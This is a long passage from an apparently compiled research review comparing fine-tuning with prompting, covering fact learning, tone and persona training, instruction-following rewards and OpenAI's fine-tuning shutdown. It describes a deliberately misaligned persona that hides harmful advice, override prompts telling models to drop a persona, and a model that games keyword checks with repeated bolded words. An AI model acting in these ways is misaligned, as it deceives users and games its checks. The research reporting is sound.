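Other errors contained phrases from the training data. Asked for the longest and shortest words in English, one model answered "Hooptown U.S.A." and "atom". One question in its training data was about Spokane, which has that nickname and hosts the world's largest basketball tournament. Another mentioned the smallest atom. The raters linked 87% of 1,000 hallucinated phrases from fully fine-tuned models to training examples on a similar concept, compared with 13.9% of 500 phrases from LoRA models. The raters made these links by reading, and the team acknowledges that tracing a phrase to its source is difficult.

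Ghosh and colleagues do not show that LoRA is safe with facts. They used the same learning rate for both methods, so the LoRA models may simply have changed less. Their results also cover only general instruction data, and they accept that training for a specific domain might teach new knowledge.

### The case against a sharp line

Zhao, Awasthi and Haghtalab call the division between customising a task and injecting knowledge "a distinction without a difference". Training a model to write in British English is close to training it to write as a British person would, then as a footballer who plays for England, then as a footballer whose team has just won the World Cup. No single step turns style into knowledge, but by the last one the model has to act as if a particular event happened, which is hard to tell apart from learning a fact.

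If so, something else must explain the gap between 96.3% and 11%. In the tone experiment, a model had to learn very little information, and both the training and the test took the form of a chat. In the Wikipedia experiment, a model had to learn hundreds of facts, many of them numbers, from long articles and then answer questions about them. To separate these factors, Zhao and colleagues invented facts about real and fictional organisms, people and companies, and about personas such as a park ranger. They trained nearly 700 Gemini models with LoRA and gave each one six kinds of test, for a total of about 4,000 experiments. Each fact got about 10,000 characters of training text, and they kept only test questions that a model could answer when given the facts in its prompt.

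- Question-and-answer pairs were the best training format for almost every test. They beat articles even when the test was to fill a gap in an article.
- Numbers were harder to learn than categories. The tuned models nearly always gave a number of the right size but often the wrong one, such as 912 donors where the answer was 578.
- Accuracy fell roughly as a power law as the number of facts rose from 20 to 4,000, although the training data grew in proportion.
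- Models that could state a fact when asked directly often failed to use it as a step in reasoning. Training on worked reasoning helped with those tests but weakened direct answers.

Facts about the model's own persona were not clearly easier or harder to learn than facts about the outside world. This is the best evidence for their position, since advice to train for behaviour assumes that the subject makes a difference. But the persona details were still facts, such as how many miles of trail the ranger knows, so the experiment does not show that a fact is as easy to learn as a tone. A tone also appears in every training reply and often in every sentence, while a single date appears in a few places and has to be exactly right.

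So the advice is a good rule of thumb, because style tasks usually involve little information, in the right format, with room for variation. But it is wrong as a claim about what fine-tuning can do. Twenty categorical facts in question-and-answer form may be reasonable to train, while a house style with 400 exceptions may not be. The experiments measured only how well models learned the new facts, so they do not address Gekhman's finding about damage to the old ones.

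### Learning new facts with less damage

In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) reproduced the damage found in the first study in newer models and greatly reduced it. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts, then tested it on other facts it knew well before training. Accuracy on these peaked at 93% after an epoch or two, once the model had learned the question format, and then fell by about 15 points as it learned the unknown facts.

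Their remedy is self-distillation. They first train for one epoch on known facts only, save a frozen copy of the model, and continue on the full set with a penalty for drifting from that copy's output:

$$L = L_{\text{SFT}} + \lambda\, D_{KL}\big(\pi_{\text{copy}}\,\|\,\pi_{\text{tuned}}\big)$$

The penalty is similar to the one in RL, but it compares the two models on the training text and puts the copy first in the divergence. With the penalty, accuracy on old facts fell by about 2 points, and the model learned nearly as many new facts as without it. LoRA and other methods that limit changes to the weights gave little protection. Accuracy on old facts was between 78% and 84% with these methods, compared with 91% with self-distillation.

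A developer who wants only the format can use a simpler method, training only the attention part of each layer. This part moves information between tokens, while the feed-forward part processes each token separately. With attention-only training, the model learned the question format but only 1% of the new facts, and its accuracy on old facts stayed at 93%. In training on 15,000 ordinary instruction examples, this method and self-distillation both kept the loss of old facts under 2 points, compared with 7.4 for standard SFT. Attention-only training lowered the quality of the replies somewhat, but self-distillation did not.

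To find the cause, Kaplan and colleagues invented places and assigned them to countries. They gave some places realistic names, such as "Bergadena", built from Bergamo and Pasadena, and gave others random codes. Training on a million facts about places with realistic names cut accuracy on real places by 39 points, compared with at most 4 points for a million facts about places with codes. The model learned both sets completely, so neither the number of facts nor practice at answering unknown questions can explain the difference. New facts seem to overwrite old ones that the model represents in a similar way.

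This counts against Gekhman's earlier suggestion that the model loses known facts because it learns a general habit of answering without knowledge. Such a habit may still affect questions the model could never answer. In *Stick to What You Know*, Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) found that Qwen3-4B could not consistently recall about a fifth of the factual claims in a crowd-written instruction dataset. They trained versions of the model on different shares of known claims, with the same number of refusals in each set, and asked for 500 biographies. The version trained only on known claims declined 214 requests, and 51.8% of its statements had support. The version trained on half known and half unknown claims declined 13, and 39.5% of its statements had support. However, the version trained only on known claims gave fewer correct statements in total, 2,679 against 4,268.

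Learning a fact well enough to answer varied questions takes a lot of text. In *SPA*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had a language model rewrite 200 Wikipedia passages as explanations, discussions, case studies and other forms, then trained Qwen2.5-7B on the results. They report 58.2% accuracy on questions about the passages with 5 synthetic versions per passage, and 70.7% with 27. They used up to 3,200 versions per passage, about 4,000 times the length of the source. They present the method as a complement to retrieval, which fetches relevant text and puts it in the prompt.

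A model may recall a fact yet fail to apply a new rule based on it to new cases. In *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It*, Mehri and Schütze (2026) trained models to give places arbitrary animal emblems according to continent, such as a crab for Paris and a zebra for Tokyo, then tested whether they gave Munich a crab. Across 70 such relations, the best predictor of success was how easily a linear classifier could read the original answer, here the continent, from the model's internal state before fine-tuning. The correlation was between 0.87 and 0.92 in each of eleven models and remained strong after controlling for how well the model could recall the answer.

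### Two refund bots

A shop might give refunds for 30 days after delivery and store credit until day 60. It might also want replies in three lines: the decision, the deadline and the next step.

One support bot states the rule correctly but in a long paragraph. It needs perhaps a hundred or a few hundred examples of the desired three-line layout, since formatting errors in Raghavendra's maths tests levelled off at about 100. The bot's own correct answers, rearranged into that layout, are a good source because they contain only claims it already makes. The set should include both refused and approved refunds, and some requests where the layout does not belong. The main factual risk is that the example replies include details the model does not know, such as courier names or processing times, because training then rewards it for supplying such details whether or not it knows them.

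The other bot does not know the rule and says 14 days. Training it on layout examples that happen to mention 30 days is a poor remedy, because the model will probably learn the layout first and the number much later. If the developer stops training early, the model could use the right layout but still give the wrong deadline. The easiest fix is to put the rule in the prompt, where it can be changed with one edit.

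If the rule has to be in the weights, the developer needs many question-and-answer pairs about it. Zhao's sets had about 39 per fact. The pairs should cover different wordings and worked cases, such as a parcel that arrived 45 days ago. Some should go from the day to the outcome and others from the outcome to the day, because models trained on "A is B" often fail to learn "B is A". *The Future of Facts* (2026) notes this problem in its review of earlier work. The training data should also include questions the bot already answers correctly, with self-distillation to protect those answers.

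Here the risk is that the model will give a plausible wrong number, or start getting similar rules wrong, such as the exchange period or the warranty, so the developer should test those as well. If the shop later extends the refund period to 45 days, someone has to retrain the model and check that it no longer gives 30.

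## Trained and prompted tone: a voice agent and a set of personas

Zhao and colleagues' Gemini models learned ten tones almost perfectly, but the experiment did not test whether a prompt would have worked as well. Most developers try a prompt first, since writing one takes a few minutes. Two studies from 2025 compare prompting with training. One trained a very small model to answer the way people speak, and the other trained three models to adopt eleven personas and then tried to prompt them to drop those personas.

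### A model that answers aloud

Text that reads well on a screen can sound stilted when speech software reads it out. In *Fine-tuning on simulated data outperforms prompting for agent tone of voice*, Marquardt and Brule (2025) wanted a natural spoken style from Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a one-billion-parameter model that Meta had already trained as an assistant. They took the model from Ultravox, a system that joins a speech recogniser to a language model, so that they could put the tuned version directly back into it. Their company, Restack, sells software for building and running AI agents.

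They simulated the training conversations:

1. Take a section of a Wikipedia article, at least 700 characters long, on any subject.
2. Have Gemini 2.0 Flash, a Google model, write a question about it and an answer.
3. Have the same model rewrite the answer in a conversational tone without changing the content.
4. Score the new answer for readability. If the score is too low, ask for a simpler version, and discard the pair if three attempts fail.

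They also rejected questions that closely resembled earlier ones. This produced 10,000 pairs, of which they set aside 1,000 for testing. In one pair, the original answer begins "The pool was shut down in 1967" and the rewritten one begins "Well, the pool closed down in 1967". Because the subjects vary at random, tone is the main thing the examples have in common.

The readability measure is the Flesch reading-ease score, a formula from long before language models:

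$$\text{score} = 206.835 - 1.015\,\frac{\text{words}}{\text{sentences}} - 84.6\,\frac{\text{syllables}}{\text{words}}$$

Higher scores mean easier text. A text that averages 15 words per sentence and 1.5 syllables per word scores about 65. Training answers had to score at least 75, and a reply in testing counted as conversational if it scored at least 60.

Marquardt and Brule tuned the small Llama with LoRA and used OpenAI's service to tune GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 mini. They gave the untuned models a detailed system prompt specifying a spoken tone, one to four sentences and a Flesch score above 60, and gave the tuned models a shorter prompt specifying only the tone. The table shows the share of conversational replies. For Llama, the ranges cover 18 combinations of training settings.

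| Model | Prompt only | 100 examples | 1,000 examples | 9,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 29.4% | 90.8% | 96.9% | 97.8% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 45.6% | 90.1% | 96.3% | 97.6% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 23.1% | 23.2–95.1% | 41.2–97.0% | 46.1–97.9% |

A hundred examples were enough for the OpenAI models, and using more than a thousand added little. Llama's results depended heavily on the settings. Only 3 of the 18 Llama configurations passed 90% with 100 examples in the detailed results, although Marquardt and Brule write that most configurations did. All three used the highest learning rate and stored the frozen weights as 8-bit integers instead of 16-bit numbers. At the lowest learning rate with 16-bit weights, only about half the replies met the threshold even after training on 9,000 examples.

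So the number of examples is a poor guide by itself. A hundred examples, seen five times in batches of 32, give the optimiser only about 16 updates, which is too few to move a model far if the steps are small. It is less clear why 8-bit storage helped. Marquardt and Brule suggest that the rounding error acts as noise and prevents the model from fitting a small dataset too closely, but they call this speculative.

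### What the readability score misses

The Flesch score depends only on the length of words and sentences, so a friendly opening doesn't raise it, and a plain answer with a few long words can fail. When asked about the advantage of a CI/CD pipeline, which automates software testing and release, the prompted GPT-4o mini answered in three short, clear sentences and scored 34. The tuned version used phrases such as "the boring stuff" and scored 75. The first answer might sound natural aloud, but the study had no listeners to judge it.

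The comparison also favours training because the same score selected the training answers and graded the results, while the prompted models had to aim for a number they could not calculate. Their prompt also contained no example answers, although Lin and colleagues had shown how effective three good examples can be. Marquardt and Brule distrust examples in prompts because a model may copy their accidental features. For instance, if the only toothbrush review in a prompt is positive, the model may be more likely to rate other toothbrush reviews as positive. That worry is reasonable, but the study did not test a prompt with examples, so it shows only that training beat one written instruction, not prompting in general.

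To check whether the replies kept the right content, Marquardt and Brule converted each reply and its reference answer into embeddings, lists of numbers that represent meaning, and measured how closely they matched. For the small Llama, similarity rose from about 0.79 to 0.85 in the successful runs. Some of that increase may come from the conversational tone the replies shared with the reference answers, and a reply with the wrong year could still match closely. The replies may well contain factual errors, because the training answers are full of details from Wikipedia that a one-billion-parameter model probably does not know, and Gekhman and colleagues found that fitting unknown facts makes a model less accurate on known ones.

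These problems limit what the study shows about tone, but the rise from 23% to 97% is large. Training at least made the model reliably use short words and sentences across unrelated subjects, which the instruction did not do.

### Eleven personas

A persona is harder to train than short sentences, because it affects what an assistant jokes about, apologises for or objects to. Companies that build chatbots train personas too, but they publish few details. In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) built an open version of the process and applied it to three models already tuned as assistants: Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B. They trained a separate copy of each model for each of 11 personas. Eight mainly concern manner: sarcastic, humorous, remorseful, nonchalant, impulsive, sycophantic, mathematical and poetic. The other three concern values: one is loving,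 one puts human flourishing first, and one is misaligned, hiding harmful suggestions in apparently helpful advice.

Training has three stages:

- **Constitution.** The researchers write about ten first-person statements that describe the persona. The humorous assistant, for example, is comfortable joking about its own imperfections.
- **Distillation.** A larger model, GLM 4.5 Air, receives the constitution as a system prompt and answers a set of questions in character. The model in training answers the same questions without the constitution. DPO then makes the in-character answers more probable relative to the model's own. The questions come from LIMA and from a new set designed to bring out the traits.
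- **Introspection.** The model now writes its own training data. It answers ten prompts about itself, such as a request for a Wikipedia-style biography, a thousand times each, and produces 2,000 ten-turn conversations in which it plays both sides. SFT on these 12,000 texts completes the training.

Distillation moves a prompt into the weights. Only the larger model has the constitution in its input, so the smaller model has to produce the persona without it. Introspection is meant to add details that the constitution leaves out. One biography from the nonchalant Llama expanded its name as "Low-key Language Assistant Meta AI". The prose varied much more in the conversations than in the biographies, and Maiya and colleagues found that this variety led to better writing after training.

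To measure the change, the team gave a model two traits, such as pedantic and supportive, and told it to adopt one without naming it. They then used GLM 4.5 Air to infer from the reply which trait the model had chosen. They used 25,000 replies to rank about 150 traits by how strongly the model favoured them. The three models' rankings had an average correlation of 0.44 before training and 0.87 after training on the loving constitution, so quite different assistants had become much more alike. The constitutions mainly describe desired behaviour, but training also made opposing traits less common. For example, training on either the loving or the flourishing persona made arrogance rarer.

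### Pressure to drop the persona

Maiya and colleagues compared their method with a system prompt and with activation steering. Steering leaves the weights alone and changes the model's internal activations *h*, the numbers that pass from layer to layer, while it writes:

$$h' = h + c\,v$$

The vector *v* is a direction associated with the trait, and *c* sets the strength of the push.

Each version of each model answered 500 questions. The team then repeated the questions with eight added instructions meant to break the persona, such as telling the model to ignore role-play and reply in a way true to its "real identity". A small classifier, trained on replies given without those instructions, predicted which of the eleven personas had produced each reply.

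On average across the personas, the prompted versions were the most fragile and often went back to sounding like a generic assistant. Steering held up well on Llama and Gemma but poorly on Qwen. The trained models had the highest average across the three base models, and the full method did better than distillation alone.

A second test used the conversation's history to put pressure on the persona. The original, untrained model wrote the first reply, and a trained version then answered "Tell me more". The first two rows of the table show how well the classifier could still identify the persona, as an F1 score, where 1 means no mistakes. The other rows show how often GLM 4.5 Air judged the fully trained model's replies to be more coherent than those of an alternative.

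| Measure | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persona after a generic reply, distillation only | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.84 |
| Persona after a generic reply, full training | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.95 |
| More coherent than prompting | 89.2% | 93.4% | 56.5% |
| More coherent than steering | 78.4% | 94.4% | 82.1% |

Steering often exaggerated the persona. When steered to be sarcastic, Llama answered a question about vaccines partly in capital letters, with a hyphenated insult several lines long. Maiya and colleagues suspect that steering forces the model to choose words to which it would normally assign a low probability.

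The coherence results deserve some caution because the judge, GLM 4.5 Air, also wrote the in-character answers used in training and may prefer replies that resemble its own. The persona tests avoid this problem by using a separate classifier. The researchers acknowledge that model-based judges can introduce bias and circularity, and recommend human raters.

### Effects on general benchmarks

Maiya and colleagues ran five standard multiple-choice benchmarks on three of the eleven personas and concluded that only the misaligned persona caused notable losses. Its score on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, fell by 8 to 19 points depending on the model. The losses probably came from the persona's deliberate design, since its constitution prescribes plausible but misleading advice and the training data therefore contained wrong answers.

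The conclusion is too favorable to the other two personas. Qwen's TruthfulQA score fell from 54.7% to 47.9% with the flourishing persona and to 47.4% with the loving one, far more than the standard error of 1.2 points. Its score on WinoGrande, a test of working out what a pronoun refers to, rose from 59.5% to about 70% with each. Llama's scores fell by between half a point and 3.3 points on every benchmark with either persona, although many of those drops are within the margin of error. Gemma's results were mixed.

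Scores did not collapse overall, but a persona can shift particular scores by several points in either direction. The benchmarks compare the probabilities of fixed answers and do not test what the model writes in conversation. A kind persona needs a separate accuracy test because training a chatbot to sound warm can make it less accurate.

### Why prompts give way

A system prompt shares the model's input with the user's messages, any pasted documents and the model's own earlier replies, all of which can shift the tone away from the one the system prompt specifies. Fine-tuning updates the model's weights, which changes the tone the model starts from.

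One way to picture this is to treat the model's reply as depending on a guess about which assistant is speaking. In simplified form, the odds of the persona over the usual assistant are

$$\text{odds} = \text{default odds} \times \text{effect of the system prompt} \times \text{effect of everything else}$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the default odds of a sarcastic reply are 1 to 100. A system prompt that multiplies them by 10,000 brings them to 100 to 1. If a user's request to stop role-playing then divides the odds by 1,000, they fall to 1 to 10 and the sarcasm usually disappears. Training can instead raise the default odds to 100 to 1. If an earlier generic reply then divides them by 20, they are still 5 to 1.

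The results are consistent with this explanation. The "Tell me more" test relies entirely on the earlier reply, and distillation alone often failed to outweigh that reply. Introspection strengthened the default further. But nobody has measured these factors inside the models, and they may not simply multiply.

This picture also helps explain why instructions to be genuine had so little effect on trained models. If sarcasm has become the model's normal manner, a sarcastic reply arguably complies with a request to be itself. The test therefore measures which manner is the default, and a trained model can pass it without disobeying the instruction. In a product, though, a user who has just described a bereavement should be able to get a sincere answer from a sarcastic assistant, so a developer who trains the persona in should check that a plain request can still turn it off.

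Marquardt and Brule's study cannot show whether the conversational tone became the model's default. Every training example and every test included a system prompt that asked for that tone, so the model may only have learned to follow the instruction better.

### The case for prompting

As with the shop's refund rule, a developer can change a prompted tone with one edit, while changing a trained tone takes revised examples and another training run. A developer can also easily see what tone a prompt specifies by reading it. Maiya's constitutions are just as readable, but the team needed 25,000 replies to map what training on them had done. A trained tone can also spread. A verbal habit that OpenAI trained into one optional ChatGPT personality also appeared outside that personality.

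Newer models also tend to follow prompts better. On the same instruction, GPT-4.1 mini gave conversational replies 45.6% of the time, compared with 29.4% for the older GPT-4o mini. That is only one pair of models, and 45.6% is still poor. Model design matters as well as age. Prompted Gemma was almost as coherent as the trained version, and Maiya and colleagues observed that it exaggerated less than the other two models when prompted. Neither study tested a model near the 2026 frontier, where the gap between prompting and training is probably smaller. There may still be a gap, since even GPT-5 was inconsistent across Dong and colleagues' variants of the same request, and those requests were easier to check than tone.

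Both studies used prompting to make their training data. One prompted Gemini 2.0 Flash to write conversational answers and used a filter to catch the failures. The other prompted GLM 4.5 Air to adopt each persona from its constitution. Training then transferred the result to smaller models that followed such prompts less well. Tuning for tone makes most sense for models like these. A voice agent has to reply quickly, which favours a small model, and Marquardt and Brule point out that a long prompt adds delay and cost to every request. A developer who already uses a large model, and can accept the delay and cost of a long prompt, has much less to gain.

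### Keeping a tuned model running

A tuned model also depends on someone continuing to host it. OpenAI's guide, OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning*, still describes the result as a model that "more reliably produces your desired style and content", but the company is closing the service. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations* page, the closure has three dates:

| Date | Who can no longer start a training job |
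|---|---|
| 7 May 2026 | Organisations that had never run one |
| 2 July 2026 | Organisations that had not used a tuned model in the previous 60 days |
| 6 January 2027 | All remaining customers of the self-serve platform |

Existing tuned models keep working until OpenAI retires the models beneath them.

*OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning* (Sawers, 2026) quotes the email in which OpenAI explained the decision to developers. OpenAI wrote that newer models such as GPT-5.5 follow instructions and formats much better, that "prompt-based approaches are now cheaper and faster", and that fewer uses therefore require tuning. The article also quotes Rinat Abdullin, an AI consultant, who thinks fine-tuning works but takes too much time and money, and carries too much risk, compared with better prompts, tools and quality control.

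The fall in demand is weak evidence about whether tuning still improves a current model, because OpenAI's customers mostly could not tune one. A developer in *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform*, a thread on the company's forum, noted that only GPT-4.1 variants were open to SFT and only o4-mini to RL, so the practical choice was between tuning an old model and prompting a new one. *The Cost of Overfitting the Harness* (2026), a blog post, argues that large developers train their models for a handful of uses and for their own harnesses, the software that supplies a model with prompts and tools, which can make the models less adaptable to other harnesses. If that is right, some outside developers will lose the ability to tune a model's weights just as prompts become less able to produce the behaviour they want.

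OpenAI will shut down both of its models in the voice study, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 mini, on 14 January 2027, along with their tuned versions. It announced this on 14 October 2026, giving three months' notice. Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026) says OpenAI's policy normally promises six months, and warns that owners of the tuned versions will have no OpenAI model left to retrain. OpenAI suggests GPT-6 Luna, an untuned model, as the replacement.

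Other tuning services remain. Microsoft continued to offer tuning of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini to customers who had signed up by 31 March 2026, but its GPT-4o deployments end a year after that date. In May 2026, as Sawers reported, companies could still tune Google's Gemini through Vertex AI and Anthropic's Claude through Amazon Bedrock. These arrangements also leave the provider in control of the base model.

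Open-weight models avoid that dependence because the developer can keep a copy of the weights. Hosted services can still do the training. Help Net Security's *Crusoe brings serverless fine-tuning to AI model development* (2026) describes one that tunes a chosen open model on a customer's data and returns weights the customer can run anywhere. The developer then has to run the model or pay a host. Marquardt and Brule, whose sponsor sells help with deployment, call it the major challenge. Training their one-billion-parameter model was a smaller job that needed only one graphics card.

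Trained LoRA matrices work only with the model they were trained on, but the training examples can be reused with another. Marquardt and Brule fine-tuned models from Meta and OpenAI on the same 9,000 pairs, and with suitable settings about 97% of each model's replies were conversational. A developer who keeps the examples and a set of tests can therefore rebuild the tone on a new model. Prompts also need testing when the model changes. OpenAI advises customers to run representative requests on the old and new models and compare the outputs, speed and cost before they switch.

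## Exact format instructions and formats not seen in training

Marquardt and Brule had to use a readability formula as a stand-in for a conversational tone, but some instructions can be checked directly. A short program can count the words in a reply, test whether the reply is valid JSON or look for a forbidden comma. Developers use such programs to measure how often a model follows an instruction, and to train it by using the program's result as the reward in RL.

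*Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023) introduced IFEval, the benchmark whose prompts Dong and colleagues varied to test consistency. Each prompt contains at least one of 25 types of instruction, such as writing a set number of paragraphs, including a required keyword or answering entirely in capitals. In late 2023, GPT-4 followed 83.6% of individual instructions but followed every instruction in only 76.9% of prompts.

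Even simple checks can give wrong results. If a prompt asks for an email that ends with a particular postscript and the model puts the postscript in bold, an exact comparison fails because of the asterisks that mark bold text. IFEval therefore has a second, looser score, which repeats the check after removing those marks, the first line, the last line or any combination of them. This score can pass replies that break the instruction. For example, a reply over the word limit may pass once its first line is removed.

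### From a check to a reward

Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, used checks like these to train models. Each training prompt combines an ordinary request with one or more constraints, and the reward adds up the results:

$$R = \sum_{i=1}^{n} v_i \, m_i \, w_i$$

Here *n* is the number of constraints, $v_i$ is the program's result for constraint *i*, and $m_i$ and $w_i$ are a multiplier and a weight that the developer sets. If a pass counts as 1, a failure counts as 0, and every $m_i$ and $w_i$ is 1, a reply that meets three of four constraints scores 3.

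The training algorithm, GRPO, samples 16 replies to each prompt and makes the ones that score above the group's average more probable. If all 16 get the same score, the prompt provides no training signal, so the method suits behaviour that varies from one reply to the next. Unlike constrained decoding, GRPO can't force a reply to follow a format, but it can reward any property that a program can check in a finished reply.

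### Familiar and unfamiliar constraints

By 2025 many models scored above 80% on IFEval, including some with only 2 billion parameters. Developers had often trained on synthetic examples of the same 25 types of constraint that IFEval tests, so a high score could reflect practice on those types more than a general ability to follow precise instructions. To test this, Pyatkin and colleagues built IFBench, which has 58 constraints that do not appear in IFEval. They collected some that users had tried and wrote the rest. One requires two statements for every question in the response, and another requires every *N*th word to be in French. They attached the constraints to unreleased requests from real users, and human annotators checked that each constraint suited its request.

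GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored below 50% on the resulting 300 prompts, though newer models may do much better. Pyatkin and colleagues attribute the gap between the two benchmarks to overfitting, but they also chose challenging constraints for IFBench, so some of the gap must come from difficulty. The comparison can't show how much.

The IFBench training experiments are better evidence because they compare the same model before and after training. They used 29 new training constraints, separate from the 58 in the test, along with IFEval's 25. RL on this mixture raised an 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model from 81.1% to 92.2% on IFEval and from 25.5% to 44.6% on IFBench. The largest gain on IFBench was in constraints on individual words, from 7% to 48%. Counting improved much less, from 45% to 53%.

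Several features of the training mix affected how far the skill spread:

- **Constraints per prompt.** Training with up to five or six constraints worked better than training with up to three, although IFEval's prompts contain at most three and IFBench's at most two.
- **Range of values.** A model that had practised limits of 20 to 40 sentences did worse on limits of 1 to 20 than one that had practised the tested range. A wider range that included the tested values worked as well as the exact range, and often better.
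- **Kinds of constraint.** Leaving out all length constraints or all keyword constraints hurt IFEval scores most. Leaving out capitalisation or layout constraints made little difference, perhaps because the model already met 94% of the layout constraints before RL, compared with 69% of the length constraints.
- **Turns.** Some training prompts asked the model to rewrite its earlier answer to fit a constraint. A Qwen2.5 model that practised only on these scored 34.7% on ordinary single-turn IFBench prompts, compared with 45.9% after single-turn training and 54.8% after a mixture of both.

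The choice between GRPO and DPO made less difference on new constraints than on old ones. With the same prompts and checks, GRPO scored about 9 or 10 points higher than DPO on IFEval but only 1 to 3 points higher on IFBench. Starting from a base model made more difference on IFBench. After RL, the base version of Qwen2.5-7B reached 53.7%, while the version already tuned as an assistant reached 45.9%. But the base models also wrote out their reasoning before answering, so either the starting point or the reasoning could explain the gap.

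LIMA's thousand well-chosen examples produced a usable assistant, but these results suggest that a model needs a wider range of examples to learn to follow exact instructions. *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* (2026) compared several methods of selecting a smaller, better training set. The selected data improved scores for knowledge and answer quality, but the full dataset gave the best results on IFEval.

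Many instructions can't be checked by a program. *VerIF* (2025) describes a reward that uses code to check constraints such as length and a language model to judge content and style. Removing the judge lowered the trained model's score on CFBench, a benchmark with a wider range of constraints, from 72% to 59%. Removing the code checks hardly changed that score but lowered the IFEval score from 84.5% to 76.2%. Training on five types of constraint also improved performance on most of the IFEval types that were missing from the training data.

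### When the constraint takes over

A program that counts keywords gives full marks to a reply that contains only those keywords. One of Pyatkin's trained models received a maths problem about how far a flower shop should cut its prices, with instructions to use certain keywords, highlight six sections and write at least 972 words. The model repeated the required words in bold, over and over, without mentioning the flowers.

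To limit this, Pyatkin and colleagues added a reward model that judges the reply as a whole. Its score *S* changes the reward only if the reply has already earned something from the constraint check *V*:

$$F = \begin{cases} V + 1 & \text{if } V > 0 \text{ and } S > \alpha \\ V - 0.5 & \text{if } V > 0 \text{ and } S \le \alpha \\ V & \text{if } V \le 0 \end{cases}$$

They set the threshold α near the average score, so a reply that meets the constraints gets a bonus if it scores above average and a deduction otherwise. The table shows the effect on the Tülu model. The AlpacaEval 2 test uses a language model to judge replies to general requests.

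| Training | IFEval | IFBench | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 81.1 | 25.5 | 33.5 |
| RL on constraint checks alone | 92.2 | 44.6 | 21.3 |
| RL on checks and the reward model | 86.1 | 30 | 31.6 |

Training on the checks alone lowered the AlpacaEval score from 33.5 to 21.3, a large fall, though Pyatkin and colleagues describe the harm as slight. AlpacaEval's requests are mostly ordinary ones, so the need to obey awkward constraints doesn't explain the fall. The habit of putting constraints first had apparently spread to requests that did not need it. Scores on maths and general knowledge fell by only 1 to 2 points.

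The mixed reward recovered most of the lost quality, but the gain on IFBench, which tests new constraints, shrank from 19 points to less than 5. That run lasted 1,100 steps, while the team's runs usually took about 2,000, so longer training might have narrowed the difference. On these figures, though, a developer has to choose between exactness and quality to some extent.

### The same question in four formats

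The format of the question can matter too, since a model may choose the right option in a multiple-choice test but fail to give the same answer when no options are listed. Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Cross-Format Robustness in Language Models with Multi-Format Training*, took 11,842 multiple-choice questions and had language models rewrite each one as a true-or-false question, a fill-in-the-blank question and an open question. Each question had three wordings per format, and a model had to answer at least two correctly to get credit for the question in that format.

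They then used SFT on GLM4-9B, a 9-billion-parameter model, and tested it on questions that were not in the training set. The training sets for the second and third rows below had the same number of examples.

| Training data | Multiple choice | True or false | Fill in the blank | Open question | Solved in all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.7% | 62.6% | 24.8% | 26.6% | 12.1% |
| Multiple choice only | 53.2% | 63.5% | 22.6% | 26.6% | 12.1% |
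| 30% of questions in all four formats | 51.6% | 73.9% | 28.0% | 30.7% | 17.0% |
| Every question in all four formats | 52.7% | 77.5% | 32.5% | 34.2% | 19.6% |

Training on multiple choice improved multiple choice and almost nothing else. Mixing formats improved all of them, and rewriting just 30% of the questions achieved much of the gain. No run left out one format while training on the other three, so the gains are for new questions in formats the model had trained on, and are not evidence that variety helps with unseen formats.

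The model also remained unreliable. For four in five questions, it still failed in at least one format after the fullest training. Liu and colleagues report that it solved 92% of questions in at least one format, up from 77%. But that figure includes lucky guesses, since random guessing would solve half the true-or-false questions under the two-out-of-three rule.

Using a larger model helped more than training did. GLM4-32B solved 26.0% of questions in all four formats before this training and 31.1% after it. Training the smaller model in every format raised its accuracy on open questions by only 1.2 points on BIG-Bench Hard, a separate set of difficult reasoning tasks.

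### Choosing from a list

Many businesses need a model to choose from a fixed list, for example the team that should handle a customer's message. A program doesn't have to read the model's written answer to get the choice. Li and Wagle (2026), in *LLM-as-Jev*, number the options, start the model's reply with "Best answer: [" and read off how probable each number is as the next piece of text. If $s_k$ is the log probability of the number *k* followed by a closing bracket, the probability of option *k* is

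$$P(k) = \frac{e^{s_k}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

Without the bracket, the text for option 1 would also be the beginning of option 12. The program always gets a valid choice, so fine-tuning only has to make the choice correct.

Li and Wagle tuned two Qwen models and tested them on Banking77, a test of sorting bank customers' messages into 77 categories. The 0.6-billion-parameter model's score rose from 22.2% to 60.5%, and the 4-billion-parameter model's rose from 69.0% to 75.2%. On a wider set of question-answering benchmarks, the smaller model's average rose from 57.9% to 59.1% and the larger one's from 78.6% to 78.9%. The training data included routing tasks similar to Banking77, so the big improvement was on new messages for a familiar task.

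The mix of training data mattered here too. When Li and Wagle trained the larger model on routing data alone, its Banking77 score rose by 7.7 points, but its score on MMLU, the test of general knowledge, fell by 4 points. When the training data also included reasoning tasks and long documents, the Banking77 score still rose by 6.2 points and the MMLU score rose slightly.

Their loss compares the allowed options only with each other, so the rest of the model's behaviour can drift. They therefore added KL penalties that keep its other probabilities close to the original model's, much as Kaplan and colleagues did to protect old facts.

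### Instructions that conflict

An exact instruction is harder to follow when another message contradicts it. The system prompt may require plain text while the user asks for a table, or a web page that the model opens may contain a conflicting instruction. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) examines how eight models handle conflicts over format, wording and style. Some models favoured the system prompt, others favoured the user, and for the rest it made no difference which message an instruction came in. Llama-3.1-8B usually followed the user, and its internal activations showed in advance which instruction it would follow.

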